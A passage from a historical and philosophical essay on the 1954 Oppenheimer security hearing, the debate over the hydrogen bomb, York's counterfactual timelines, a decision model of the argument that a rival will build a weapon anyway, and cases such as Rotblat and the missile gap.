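Smyth had the better argument about risk. The AEC had known of Oppenheimer's past associations for years, and the majority could point to few important new facts apart from his contradictions under cross-examination. Two other things had changed since 1947. In April 1953 Eisenhower had tightened the rules to require that an official's employment be "clearly consistent with the interests of national security". Oppenheimer had also opposed the hydrogen bomb, and Strauss, who had fought for it, had become chairman. The stricter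 rules might have brought any old file back into question, but they do not explain why the chairman's side bugged the defence.

### Did it discourage unwelcome advice?

The decision did not formally forbid anything. Gray and Morgan wrote that "no man should be tried for the expression of his opinions", and Nichols and the commissioners all denied wanting to do so. A scientist who had never lied to a security officer could have read the final opinions and felt safe.

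Many scientists read the record differently. Garrison asked, "How can a scientist risk advising the Government," if a later board might weigh his enthusiasm for an official programme? The council of the American Physical Society, whose president that year was Bethe, made the same point in June. It warned that an adviser who feared a change in the political mood might give safe advice instead of sound advice. The Press' *Protest by U.S. Scientists* (1954) reported a call to review the security system on the ground that it was now motivated more by "the risks of politics" than by leaks. Staff at Los Alamos signed the petition described in Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The petition that sought to clear Oppenheimer's name*. Their support is telling because they worked at the laboratory whose progress he had supposedly obstructed.

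The AEC gave witnesses another reason to be cautious about criticizing a colleague or a policy in a closed government hearing, because their words might soon be published. Gray had told witnesses more than thirty times that the AEC would not take the initiative in releasing their testimony. On 15 June, before the commissioners had ruled, the AEC published the testimony, minus its secret passages, in a 992-page book. Strauss had not asked the witnesses' permission. The AEC also supplied a list of highlights that drew attention to the parts most damaging to Oppenheimer.

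These are good reasons to expect a chilling effect, but the protests of 1954 were predictions made by people trying to change the outcome. Advice that scientists decide not to give usually leaves no record. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transcript of 1954 Oppenheimer Hearing Declassified in Full* quotes the historian Priscilla McMillan on the damage to respect for independent scientific thinking. Her comment is a judgement of the climate and does not identify particular advice that officials would otherwise have heard.

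Bethe's later career is evidence that the hearing did not silence scientists generally. After defending Oppenheimer under oath, he still advised Eisenhower and later argued publicly against missile defence. But he had a professorship and an enormous reputation. A younger physicist at a weapons laboratory, who would lose his job along with his clearance, had far more reason to keep quiet, and his silence would be the hardest to detect.

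Oppenheimer was the government's best-known critic of relying on very large bombs, and after the hearing it could no longer consult him about anything secret. That is the only loss that doesn't have to be inferred. His treatment also gave later advisers a reason to hesitate before questioning official assumptions.

### The order of December 2022

On 16 December 2022, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm, whose department had inherited the AEC's work, vacated, or cancelled, the 1954 decision. In the Department of Energy's *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022), she said that the AEC had used "a flawed process that violated the Commission's own regulations". In her order, she concluded that these failures were "material to the fairness of the proceeding".

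According to the news report *Oppenheimer wrongly stripped of security clearance, US says* (2022), Granholm also found that the AEC's political leaders had wanted to "discredit Oppenheimer in public debates over nuclear weapons policy". She cited an AEC lawyer who had reviewed the case years later and concluded that "the system failed". Her finding supports Garrison's suspicion in 1954 that the dispute over weapons policy lay behind a case about character.

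Granholm did not rule on whether Oppenheimer should have had his clearance. She left open how much weight a fair board should have given the Chevalier incident, and no new board could consider the question because Oppenheimer had died in 1967.

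## Was the committee right to oppose the Super?

The General Advisory Committee was probably right that the United States could safely have held back from developing the hydrogen bomb for several years. Its technical doubts were sounder than its members realized. The committee had little reason to expect the Soviet Union to hold back too, though the United States would have lost almost nothing by making Moscow a serious offer.

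People who have judged the committee's advice often disagree because they are judging different parts of it. As Galison and Bernstein point out, Oppenheimer and Conant opposed building the Super even if the Soviets built it. That position depends on whether America would have been safe without any agreement, which Herbert York examined. Fermi and Rabi wanted a joint pledge not to build it, and Bundy and Bethe were more interested in whether such a pledge could have worked.

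### York's alternative histories

York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, defended the committee in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), published soon after the government declassified most of the committee's report, and again in his book *The Advisors* (1976).

York supposed that the United States had renounced the Super in January 1950 and that the Soviets had ignored the decision. He assumed that America would have followed the rest of the committee's advice by improving its fission bombs and testing the booster, while a few theorists kept studying the Super. The Soviet test of a layered bomb in August 1953 would then have alarmed Washington into starting a crash programme. York worked out two versions of what might have followed, which differ only in how soon the Soviets build a two-stage bomb.

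| Event | What happened | York's "most probable" alternative | York's "worst plausible" alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| US tests a 500-kiloton fission bomb | November 1952 | November 1952 or earlier | November 1952 or earlier |
| Soviets test the layered bomb | August 1953 | August 1953 | August 1953 |
| US tests a bomb of several megatons | November 1952 | September 1955 to April 1956 | September 1955 to April 1956 |
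| Soviets test a two-stage bomb | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |

York estimated the American dates by applying the real programme's timeline to a later start. The United States took a little under three years from Truman's decision to the Mike test, so the same effort starting in August 1953 would have produced a test in about April 1956. York thought it would probably have gone faster. The programme would have had broader support after a Soviet hydrogen explosion than it had in 1950, the booster test would have provided measurements of fusion, and the computers that had only just been ready for Mike would have been in full use.

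Even in the worst case, then, the two countries would have tested their first very large bombs within a few months of each other. York thought that gap would not have mattered, because it usually takes several years to get from a successful prototype to a large number of weapons, and America had more production capacity. He called the common belief that following the committee's advice would have led to disaster "almost surely wrong".

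Lewis Strauss had argued that if America had waited for a successful Soviet test, there was no reason to think it would have had time to catch up. Bundy, in The New York Review of Books, called this "almost surely nonsense" and cited York's comparison of the tests. The nine-month gap between Mike and the Soviet layered bomb supported Strauss's fear. If only two-stage bombs count, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists insisted, the gap was three years, and the 1950 decision looks much less urgent.

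### Do York's dates hold up?

The Russian archives, which opened after York wrote, support his case in one way and weaken it in another. Stalin ordered a high-priority programme after Truman's announcement and largely because of it, whereas York believed that both governments had started theirs at about the same time. Without the announcement, the layered bomb might well have come later than August 1953, so York's worst case may overestimate how fast the Soviets would have progressed.

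York's "most probable" date of 1957 or 1958 is less well supported. He reasoned that Mike had shown the Soviets that a much better design existed, and that its fallout may have given them useful information. But Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that Moscow did not know how powerful Mike had been, and that the American tests of 1954 seem to have prompted the Soviet discovery. This correction alone does little to weaken York's estimate, because in his alternative worlds the United States would not have carried out the 1954 tests either. The state of Soviet research is a bigger problem for the estimate. By early 1954 Soviet designers were running out of other designs and had already sketched a two-stage bomb, so they might have needed only another year or two to finish the idea without any American hint. York's worst case is therefore easier to believe now than it was in 1975.

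York's American dates depend on a weak assumption, which he hardly discussed, that somebody would find the Teller–Ulam concept within about two years of August 1953. Bethe called that discovery a miracle of the kind that happens occasionally in science and said it would be "folly to count on" another.

York's assumption has some support. Ulam found his half of the concept while studying fission weapons, and the committee wanted more work on those. Bethe thought Teller's half probably owed something to the design of a fusion experiment that Los Alamos added to its 1951 tests after Truman's decision. Under a renunciation, that experiment would presumably not have gone ahead. So America might have found the concept late, or it might have found half of it in 1951 with no hydrogen bomb programme to use it. The second possibility would have made the renunciation very hard to maintain, since several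 of its supporters changed their minds when they saw the real design.

If the discovery had come late, the Soviets might have been the only country with megaton bombs for some years. York's dates cannot rule this out. The committee's case would then have depended on its other argument, that fission bombs were enough to deter an attack.

### Were fission bombs enough?

The United States tested its largest fission bomb, called King, on 16 November 1952, two weeks after Mike. It yielded 500 kilotons, about 25 times as much as the Nagasaki bomb. According to York, Bethe had first proposed it as a substitute for the Super programme, and the government built it in case the hydrogen bomb failed.

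King would have been slightly more powerful than the layered bomb the Soviets tested nine months later. York concluded that in his alternative worlds the Soviet test would have let Moscow catch up with America in the size of a single explosion but not overtake it.

The two-stage Soviet bomb of 1955 yielded 1.6 megatons even at reduced power. But because the area a blast destroys grows more slowly than its energy, the bomb would have destroyed only about twice the area that King could, and Mike about seven times King's area. Two Kings could have done about as much damage as this first true Soviet superbomb, but they would have required a lot of uranium or plutonium, and fission bombs could not have been made large enough to match later Soviet weapons.

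America also had more weapons. Holloway puts the American stockpile in 1953 at about 1,000 fission bombs and the Soviet one at around a tenth of that. He also describes a later study by the Russian weapons laboratory at Sarov, which found that America could not have won a war against the Soviet Union with its 1953 arsenal, but that by 1957, with hydrogen bombs and perhaps 5,000 weapons in all, it could have turned the country into a radioactive desert. The committee had said that atomic reprisals would be "comparably effective" to the use of a Super. If that meant equally destructive, the Sarov study suggests the committee was wrong. But a country can deter an attack without being able to win the war that follows, and a Soviet attack in 1953 would have risked retaliation with about a thousand atomic bombs.

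America's atomic bombs would have deterred Stalin only if he feared them, and the evidence on this is mixed. Holloway says that Soviet military planning under Stalin treated atomic bombs as larger versions of ordinary ones and did not consider them decisive, which counts against the committee. But Stalin did not want a war soon. He expected one in twenty or thirty years, although during the Korean War he began to worry that it would come earlier. Nothing in Holloway's account suggests that Stalin or his successors would have attacked America because they had a better bomb for a year or two.

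York also said little about whether enough American bombers would have got through. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, worried about this in 1952 while arguing for restraint. He thought America's ability to deliver atomic bombs to the centre of Soviet power might decline much faster than the Soviet ability to do the same to America. If only a few bombers could reach their targets, the explosive power each one carried would matter a lot. This was a better military reason for the Super than most of those its supporters gave in 1949. But it would have taken some years to become pressing, and York's argument was about a delay of a few years.

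Bundy accepted York's argument "technically, but not politically", because an apparent Soviet success would have damaged a president who had renounced the bomb. Newspapers would have called the Soviet layered bomb of August 1953 the first hydrogen bomb, and hearing about King would have comforted few voters. Bundy was surely right about the politics. America did explode Mike first, and McCarthy still blamed Communists in government for an eighteen-month delay. But the committee had advised on the danger to the country, not on the political damage to a president.

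### The technical judgement

The committee had given the Super a better than even chance of success within five years. Some critics later suggested that its members exaggerated the technical problems because they opposed the bomb on ethical grounds. York replied that the forecast "could hardly have been more positive" given what anyone knew in 1949.

The committee was too optimistic about the only design then under discussion, since the classical Super failed within about a year of serious checking. Bethe wrote that the committee's scepticism proved "far more justified than the GAC itself had dreamed". America had a hydrogen bomb within three years, but it used an idea that neither the committee nor Teller had foreseen. The committee's objections about cost and size were also reasonable for the classical Super, though the new concept soon made them out of date.

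The committee accepted that the Soviets might succeed in building the bomb and argued that America's atomic bombs would be an adequate reply. Its advice did not depend on the Soviet programme being slow, so the large bomb that the Soviets tested six years later does not by itself refute that advice.

The committee was right that the design was bad, but that was a poor reason to rule out every other one. Bethe described a middle course in which the government, in 1949, could have ordered more theoretical work at Los Alamos, put off major work on hardware, and used the time to think about policy. He believed this would have lost no time, and the events of 1950 largely support him, because the year's most important finding came from two people calculating by hand. It might have slowed the work a little, since the 1951 experiment probably helped Teller, but it would have given the bomb's supporters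 most of what they could have used in 1950.

Bundy suspected that disgust at the lobbying by Teller, Lawrence and Strauss had pushed Oppenheimer into a position that was "logically weak and politically unappealing". The evidence better supports Oppenheimer's own explanation, that he had followed Conant. Either way, the majority gave Truman no recommendation he could accept in part, and a president who thought the Soviets might be working on the bomb was not going to promise unconditionally never to build it.

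### Could the pledge have worked?

In 1954 Bethe still thought the joint pledge proposed by Fermi and Rabi was worth defending. He admitted that the Soviets would possibly, "perhaps likely", have refused it, but he thought a refusal would have been valuable propaganda and would have gone far to persuade American scientists to work on the bomb with enthusiasm. Persuading them would have been a considerable benefit, given how much trouble Teller had recruiting physicists a few months later.

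Bethe did not expect the Soviets to cheat if they accepted the agreement. Like Fermi and Rabi, he relied on tests being detectable. He wrote that "without any inspections" each side would know immediately if the other had broken the agreement.

This was probably true of the United States, but not yet of the Soviet Union, which could not confidently identify even Mike. Soviet aircraft were collecting debris from American tests by 1954, and a treaty would have given Moscow a reason to start sooner. But in 1950, Stalin would have had to accept a ban that he was less able to check than Truman was.

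The two governments would also have had to settle what the ban covered. Bundy's version, read strictly, might have prohibited the booster test that the committee strongly favoured. A looser limit might have let the Soviets test a layered bomb, which got most of its energy from fission. Negotiators could perhaps have agreed on a limit, but nobody in 1949 had begun to work one out.

Bundy pointed out that the 1963 ban on tests in the atmosphere had by then lasted almost twenty years without inspectors. This shows that such a ban can be checked, but it is weaker evidence that governments would accept one in place of the bomb, because in 1963 both sides already had large hydrogen bombs and could go on testing underground.

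There is little sign that Stalin would have agreed not to build the hydrogen bomb. Sakharov dismissed the idea of an agreement altogether. In Holloway's account of Stalin's atomic policy, Stalin wanted his own bomb as quickly as possible and wanted to deny America any diplomatic advantage from having one first. He accused his foreign minister, Molotov, of being too soft on the West, and he believed that if the Americans thought they could intimidate him, they would keep trying. He could easily have seen an American offer to stop as another attempt at pressure by the side with far more atomic bombs.

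Holloway changed his mind about a similar question while writing *Stalin and the Bomb*. At first he sympathized with Niels Bohr's hope that telling Stalin about the atomic bomb during the war could have led to cooperation. He came to think that Stalin would have wanted a bomb anyway, but that franker talk might have made relations less poisonous. A pledge on the hydrogen bomb would have required more than frankness, but it would also have come before Stalin had ordered anyone to build one. He could have left the project with the theorists more easily in January 1950 than at any later time.

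York argued that if American restraint had delayed the invention of very large bombs for long enough, Eisenhower and Khrushchev would have been in power, and he thought both were more serious about arms limitation than Truman and Stalin had been. Holloway gives this some support, reporting that Khrushchev told his son he was unable to sleep when he first learned what nuclear weapons could do. But Khrushchev also made nuclear threats over Berlin, so his restraint could not be relied on. York gave the outcome he hoped for much less than an even chance, but argued that it was still worth a small risk. That seems right if the risk was as small as he calculated, though his calculation is weakest where it depends on Americans finding the Teller–Ulam concept in time.

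### Why nobody made the offer

Bundy cautioned that he was "not prescribing a better path for history". He thought hydrogen bombs might even have had some uses in a moderate policy of deterrence. But he was troubled that the American government chose between racing ahead and falling behind without examining any other option.

He blamed secrecy, narrow staff work, bitterness between the two sides and Truman's habit of leaving the analysis to others. Ken Young and Warner Schilling also looked for the answer in how the government worked, and they trace the conflict over the bomb to the separate interests of the bodies involved. According to the Saltzman Institute's *Ken Young and Warner Schilling Published in New Book Super Bomb*, their book draws on newly released archives and on interviews from the period with more than sixty political, military and scientific figures.

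This kind of explanation means that the committee's defeat is poor evidence that its advice was bad, because no one had compared that advice with the alternatives on their merits. It does not show that the committee was right, since a government can reach a good decision through a quarrel between departments. The explanation also helps account for what happened to the pledge. The Air Force wanted the weapon, Los Alamos and the AEC had programmes to run, and the State Department was committed to its 1946 plan for full international control. None of them had its own reason to work on a limited ban.

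### The second chance, in 1952

In April 1952 the State Department set up a panel of consultants on disarmament, with Oppenheimer as chairman. The other members were Bush, Allen Dulles of the CIA, John Dickey of Dartmouth College and Joseph Johnson of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. By then the United States had a hydrogen bomb design that its scientists expected to work and was preparing to test it in the autumn.

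According to the State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952), the panel and department officials discussed on 6 May how to find out whether the Soviets were sincere about disarmament. Dulles suggested that each country open one factory or armament installation to neutral inspectors. Bush proposed that America promise not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviets promised the same. America would then learn, without needing inspectors, whether the Soviets kept their word.

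Bush's idea was essentially the 1949 pledge, presented as a way to gather evidence. Paul Nitze, who had succeeded Kennan as head of policy planning, had just told the meeting that the Soviets probably valued disarmament talks as a forum for propaganda and did not want progress. Bush's idea would have been an easy way to test that opinion.

The panel later recommended against holding the first test, but it was slow to reach a firm view. Bundy worked for the panel and wrote up its minutes. On 3 July, four months before the test, he warned Dulles in a letter released by the CIA (1952) that the minutes made the discussions look more definite than they were, and that the true state of the deliberations was "far from clear".

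Bush took the case privately to Acheson, who was unwilling to change a plan with so much technical and political momentum. Nobody asked Truman to postpone the test for the sake of an agreement. Some people did suggest waiting until after the presidential election a few days later, but Truman thought that would let politics interfere with national security.

Waiting was safer for the United States in 1952 than in 1950, because it now had a workable design and could have tested Mike soon after any Soviet violation. Officials expected the first hydrogen bombs to enter the stockpile about eighteen months after a successful test. If they had delayed Mike by a year and kept to that schedule, the weapons would have been ready in the spring of 1955, some months before the Soviets tested their own two-stage bomb. The political risk was much greater, because the Soviets would have exploded their layered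 bomb in the meantime.

Stalin, however, had more to give up than in 1950. His designers were due to test a bomb in March 1953, and the Americans would have kept their knowledge of a better one. He would very probably have refused, or accepted and gone on preparing. But he died that March, four months after Mike, so even a short postponement would have left the decision to his successors.

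## When is "someone else will build it" a good reason?

"Someone else will build it" is a good reason for a government to build a dangerous weapon if a rival is likely to build it even if the government holds back, and if facing that rival without the weapon would be worse than both sides having it. The reason is weaker if the government's own work makes the rival more likely to build the weapon. For an individual, the argument can show that taking a job on the weapon would do little extra harm, but that alone is not a reason to take the job.

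### Comparing the two choices

Let p₀ be the chance that the rival builds the weapon if we abstain, and p₁ the chance that it builds if we build. V is the value we put on an outcome. The two choices are then worth:

Abstaining = p₀ × V(rival alone) + (1 − p₀) × V(neither)

Building = p₁ × V(both) + (1 − p₁) × V(us alone)

The rival claim is that the chance p₀ is high and, if we take "whatever we do" literally, equal to p₁. The better-us-first claim is about the values rather than the chances.

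These numbers are illustrative, since nobody in 1949 put figures on the outcomes. Suppose a world where neither side has the weapon scores 0, one where only we have it scores −10, one where both have it scores −50, and one where only the rival has it scores −100. If we build, the rival is 95 per cent likely to build too, so the expected score is 0.95 × −50 + 0.05 × −10 = −48. If we abstain, the expected score is −100 × p₀, where p₀ is the probability that the rival builds anyway. Building is therefore better when p₀ exceeds 0.48.

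| Value of a rival monopoly | Building is better if p₀ exceeds | The same threshold if our choice does not affect the rival |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| −60 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| −40 | Never | Never |

In the last column, the rival is equally likely to build whether or not we do. In the top row, a one-in-six chance that the rival builds is enough to justify building, because doing so insures against a disaster. McMahon's best argument for the Super was of this kind. But if American work would provoke the Soviets, as its critics warned, the threshold is nearly three times as high.

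Strauss and the General Advisory Committee disagreed about how likely the Soviets were to build a Super, but they also belong in different rows of the table. Strauss and the Joint Chiefs belong at the top because they feared a Soviet monopoly most. The committee's majority thought atomic bombs were an adequate reply to a Soviet Super, so they belong near the bottom, where building is never the better choice, however likely a Soviet Super is. Fermi was somewhere in between.

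The formula leaves out time. If restraint would only postpone the rival's bomb, as it probably would have in 1950, p₀ may be low over the next three years and high over the next fifteen, and the benefit of abstaining is the delay. A rival's monopoly may also be brief, as in York's worst case, and V(rival alone) would then be much less bad than Strauss feared.

The formula also counts only outcomes, so someone who thinks building a weapon of genocide is wrong, whatever the rival does, will reject it as the way to decide.

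### How the argument can make itself true

Suppose both governments hold the values in the top row and neither can see what the other is doing. If each is sure the other will hold back, both hold back, because 0 is better than −10. If each is sure the other will build, both build, because −50 is better than −100. Each will build if it thinks the chance of the other building is above one in six. Two governments that would both prefer a world without the weapon can therefore both build it, and each can cite the other's programme as proof that it was right.

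Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each side would hold back if it were sure the other would too. If each side instead sees sole possession as a gain, say +10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by building, no matter what it expects the other to do. Reassurance is then not enough, and only a penalty for building will stop them.

Something like the assurance game happened between 1948 and 1950. Officials on each side inferred a hydrogen bomb programme from what the other side's scientists knew, and Truman's announcement then prompted Stalin's order. The fear was not wholly self-fulfilling, because Soviet work was already under way, but each side's fear helped to create the threat that the other feared.

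A pledge can help by lowering p₀. In the top row of the table, if p₀ is 0.7, abstaining is worth −70 and building is better. If a joint pledge cut p₀ to 0.3, abstaining would be worth −30 and would be the better choice. A pledge that leaves some risk of cheating can still be enough if it brings p₀ below the threshold.

It could do this by convincing the rival that we will not build, or by making a violation easy to detect, so that the rival expects us to follow quickly and gains little from going first. Fermi and Rabi's pledge could have worked in both ways, whereas a unilateral promise works only if the rival believes it.

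Pledges become harder as more parties gain the ability to act. If ten countries each have an independent 10 per cent chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is about 65 per cent. Armstrong (2016), a philosopher at Oxford, gives the example of spraying sulphates into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, which is cheap enough for almost any country. The country that starts is likely to be the one with the lowest estimate of the costs and the highest estimate of the benefits. This is called the unilateralist's curse. It strengthens the rival claim, because restraint by most countries will not prevent the project. But if a country about to go first is the only one that thinks the project worthwhile, that is some evidence that it has misjudged the project.

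### A race in which caution costs time

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race in which teams can go faster by taking fewer precautions. They designed the model for artificial intelligence but thought it could apply to other races where finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. Each chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. A team with an enmity of 0 values a rival's success as much as its own, and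 one with an enmity of 1 considers it as bad as a disaster.

The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, so the cut also adds ε/n to its risk of disaster. The gain and the added risk balance when s = μ/(en). If that figure is above 1, teams choose complete safety.

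The table applies the model's formulas to a race in which μ is 2, which means the largest possible gap in capability counts twice as much as abandoning all precautions.

| Chance of disaster | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
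| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity never makes the race safer, and more teams usually make it more dangerous. Extra teams can help when each knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because the winner is then less likely to be a weak team taking desperate risks. Information about capabilities also increases the danger. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut precautions. Without that information, it has less reason to do so because it might already be well ahead.

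The history of the bomb seems to conflict with this because the uncertainty was of a different kind. The model's teams know they are in a race and are unsure only of how capable everyone is. Officials in 1949 did not know whether there was a race, and that ignorance fed the fear of a rival. Reliable news that the Soviet government had not yet ordered a hydrogen bomb would have weakened the case for haste.

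The model assumes the rival claim and so cannot support it, because no team in the model can decide not to race. It also fits the Super badly, because people in 1949 were mainly afraid of a hydrogen bomb that worked. It is more useful for examining the better-us-first claim. In the model, believing that your own success would be far better than a rival's counts as enmity, and when every team believes this, every team has more reason to take risks. A newcomer who joins because the others are careless also increases the number of teams, which usually increases the danger the newcomer hoped to reduce.

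Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries, merging teams, and agreeing that everyone will take more care than the race would allow. Secrecy lowers the risk in some versions of the model, but they point out that it can make such agreements harder to reach.

### If I refuse, someone else will take the job

A scientist offered weapons work can make the same argument about a single job, as Bethe later did about his. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known example in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973, with J. J. C. Smart). George, a chemist in poor health with small children, cannot find work. An older colleague can get him a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to another chemist, who is likely to pursue the research with more zeal.

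Utilitarians, who judge acts by how much they improve everyone's welfare, should easily conclude that George ought to take the job, because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams objected that this reasoning makes George as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does. It also lets other people's aims decide how he must live, since another chemist's enthusiasm for the weapons would oblige George to work on them even though he hates them.

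A utilitarian may call George's reluctance squeamish. Williams replied that the reluctance expresses George's judgement that the work is wrong. Telling him to weigh it against his salary as just an unpleasant feeling assumes the utilitarian view he is being asked to accept.

In Williams's other example, a traveller called Jim can save nineteen captives by shooting one himself. If he refuses, soldiers will kill all twenty. Williams wrote that if Jim refused and the captain told him "you leave me with no alternative", the captain would be lying. Similarly, a rival that builds a weapon in response to ours has still made its own decision. Truman also made a decision, even though he reportedly said there was no choice.

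Jonathan Glover answered Williams in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He saw that the weapons scientist's excuse would also cover hired killers and torturers, since somebody will always take those jobs. But he thought that consequences should still decide the matter, and that people who use the excuse usually overlook some of them. A scientist who refuses can look for more useful research, which the replacement might never have done. Refusing on principle may also influence colleagues, and it leaves the scientist free to criticize the work without seeming hypocritical.

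Glover also considered the scientist who takes the job intending to work slowly. George would have to do roughly the same for his acceptance to do any good. Such a scientist would have to deceive his employers for years, and Glover doubted that people can keep such dishonesty out of the rest of their lives.

Glover also argued that contributions too small to notice still count. In his example, a hundred bandits each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, but they all go hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit still does a hundredth of the damage to each villager. By this reasoning, a physicist who brings a bomb forward by a day cannot dismiss that day as negligible. But the argument covers only people who add to the harm, so it doesn't apply to George, because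 someone else would take his place if he refused.

People often respond to George's colleague by asking what would happen if everyone took such jobs. Glover found this unhelpful. A fair version of the question is what would happen if everyone took the job *when someone equally able would otherwise take it*, and the answer is again that little would change. Applying the test without considering what others will do can lead to terrible decisions. For example, a country facing a nuclear-armed rival could conclude that it should disarm alone, because the world would be better if everyone disarmed.

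Glover admitted that the consequences will sometimes favour taking the job, especially for an obscure scientist with a large family and no other prospects. He had little sympathy for refusing in such cases. The novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn had said that a brave person lets the lie come into the world, but not through him. Glover thought that keeping one's hands clean in this way can be a form of self-regard that leaves other people worse off. He could still admire those who refused, because good people can act on a mistaken principle.

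The legal philosopher John Gardner also doubted Solzhenitsyn's principle. In *Complicity and Causality* (2007), he argued that accomplices to a wrong must contribute causally to it, which they do by affecting what the main wrongdoers do. He thought that we should in principle care as much about other people's wrongs as about our own, but that we are usually better placed to prevent our own.

This does not excuse George, because a person can contribute to an outcome without changing whether it happens. Stewart's *Overdetermined Atrocities* describes a firing squad of eight soldiers, each of whom can say that the prisoner would have died even if he had not fired. If that meant none of them had contributed, it would follow that nobody killed the prisoner. George's results would likewise be used in the weapons, even if another chemist would have produced similar ones.

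The colleague's best argument is that George's clean conscience does nothing for the people these weapons kill. If the other chemist would do more damage, George's refusal would harm other people rather than George. This argument is strong when someone else is certain to take the job and would do much more damage, but George's best reply is that his colleague can't be sure of either. If the replacement would do exactly the same work, accepting is no worse than refusing, but George still needs another reason to accept. In the story he has one because he needs to support his family, but a scientist with other good offers would not.

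### The German bomb and Joseph Rotblat

The fear of a German atomic bomb is the clearest case in which the claim that a rival would build the weapon was false. In *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026) conclude that a German bomb programme "was never started". The German army withdrew from uranium research in 1942. That June the munitions minister, Albert Speer, became convinced that a bomb was futile and backed the V-2 rocket. The American bomb programme, the Manhattan Project, formally began in August and cost 2 billion dollars, while the whole German nuclear project cost an estimated 10 million marks.

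The historian Mark Walker thinks the German physicists did as much as they could with what they had. Popp and colleagues sharply disagree. But both accept that the German state never made the industrial effort that a bomb required, which is what matters for the claim that a rival would build one.

Preston (2017) writes that the Allies, working from fragments of intelligence and fearing the worst, wrongly assumed that Germany was trying to build a bomb. Starting the Manhattan Project was still reasonable. Popp and colleagues think Germany might have made a few plutonium bombs if it had begun a determined effort by about mid-1940, and a Nazi monopoly would have been about as bad as any outcome could be. Because the Allied work was secret, it was also unlikely to provoke Germany into starting. This case fits the last column of the first table, where even a small chance that someone else will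 build the weapon is a good enough reason to build it.

That justification held only while Germany might build a bomb. With p₀ close to zero, abstaining leads to a world without the weapon, and building leads to one where we alone have it. Anyone who prefers the first outcome should then stop, and continuing would require a different argument.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, did stop working on the bomb. In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, recorded in 1989, he said that fear of the Germans had been his only reason for doing the work. He had hesitated for months in 1939. His professor in Warsaw could find nothing wrong with his rough calculations but said he would not do such work himself. The German invasion of Poland then overcame Rotblat's scruples. He began research in Liverpool under James Chadwick and followed him to Los Alamos in January 1944.

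There he saw how much labour and money the bomb demanded, and began to doubt that Germany could build one during a war. In March, over dinner, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, shocked him by saying that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat recalled Chadwick telling him in October that, according to intelligence, the Germans were not working on a bomb. A tribute in The New York Review of Books traces the news to documents that an American mission found in Strasbourg, which would put it slightly later. He asked to leave, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

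Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because of Germany, but they stayed. By his account, they most often said they were curious whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, which was a serious argument but not the one that had brought them there. Others feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most scientists had no scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how it would be used.

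Rotblat's departure did not stop the bomb, so in that sense the replacement claim was true of him. It could not easily influence his colleagues either, because a security officer forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. He had to say he was worried about his wife in Poland. Glover's best argument for refusing was that it could influence other scientists, and secrecy largely removed that effect. The other benefits came later, when Rotblat moved into medical physics and helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament.

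Forty years after leaving Los Alamos, he was still unsure what he would do if a similar threat arose. He was not an absolute pacifist, he wrote, and "I cannot guarantee that I would not behave in the same way".

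## Did rivals build anyway in later weapons cases?

Rivals usually did build the weapon in the end, but often later or in smaller numbers than forecast, and sometimes only after the United States had built it. The clearest case of a rival building while the other side stopped is the Soviet biological weapons programme, which grew enormously after President Richard Nixon gave up American biological weapons in 1969. Even then, the United States probably lost little by stopping. The claim that someone else would do the work was mostly right when companies refused military work. After an AI supplier rejected the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, its competitors took over about 90 per cent of its classified work in under seven months.

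### The missile gap, 1957–61

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Two months later it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. American intelligence agencies quickly raised their forecasts of how many ICBMs the Soviets would deploy.

| American estimate | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
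| December 1957 | Up to 10 prototypes between mid-1958 and mid-1959 |
| August 1958 | Capacity for 100 in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| 1959 series | 35 on launchers by mid-1960, and 140–200 by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | No more than 25 in existence |

The estimate of August 1958 described what Soviet industry *could* produce. The estimates were secret, but the CIA talking paper *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* reported that both critics and defenders of President Eisenhower's administration used the estimates' general thrust in public. They compared the missiles the Soviets might build with those America planned to build, and the difference became known as the missile gap. Supporters of the Super had likewise moved from what the Soviets could build to what they would build in 1949. The paper acknowledged that the estimates had "grossly overestimated" Soviet prospects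 and that the agencies did not correct the error until 1961.

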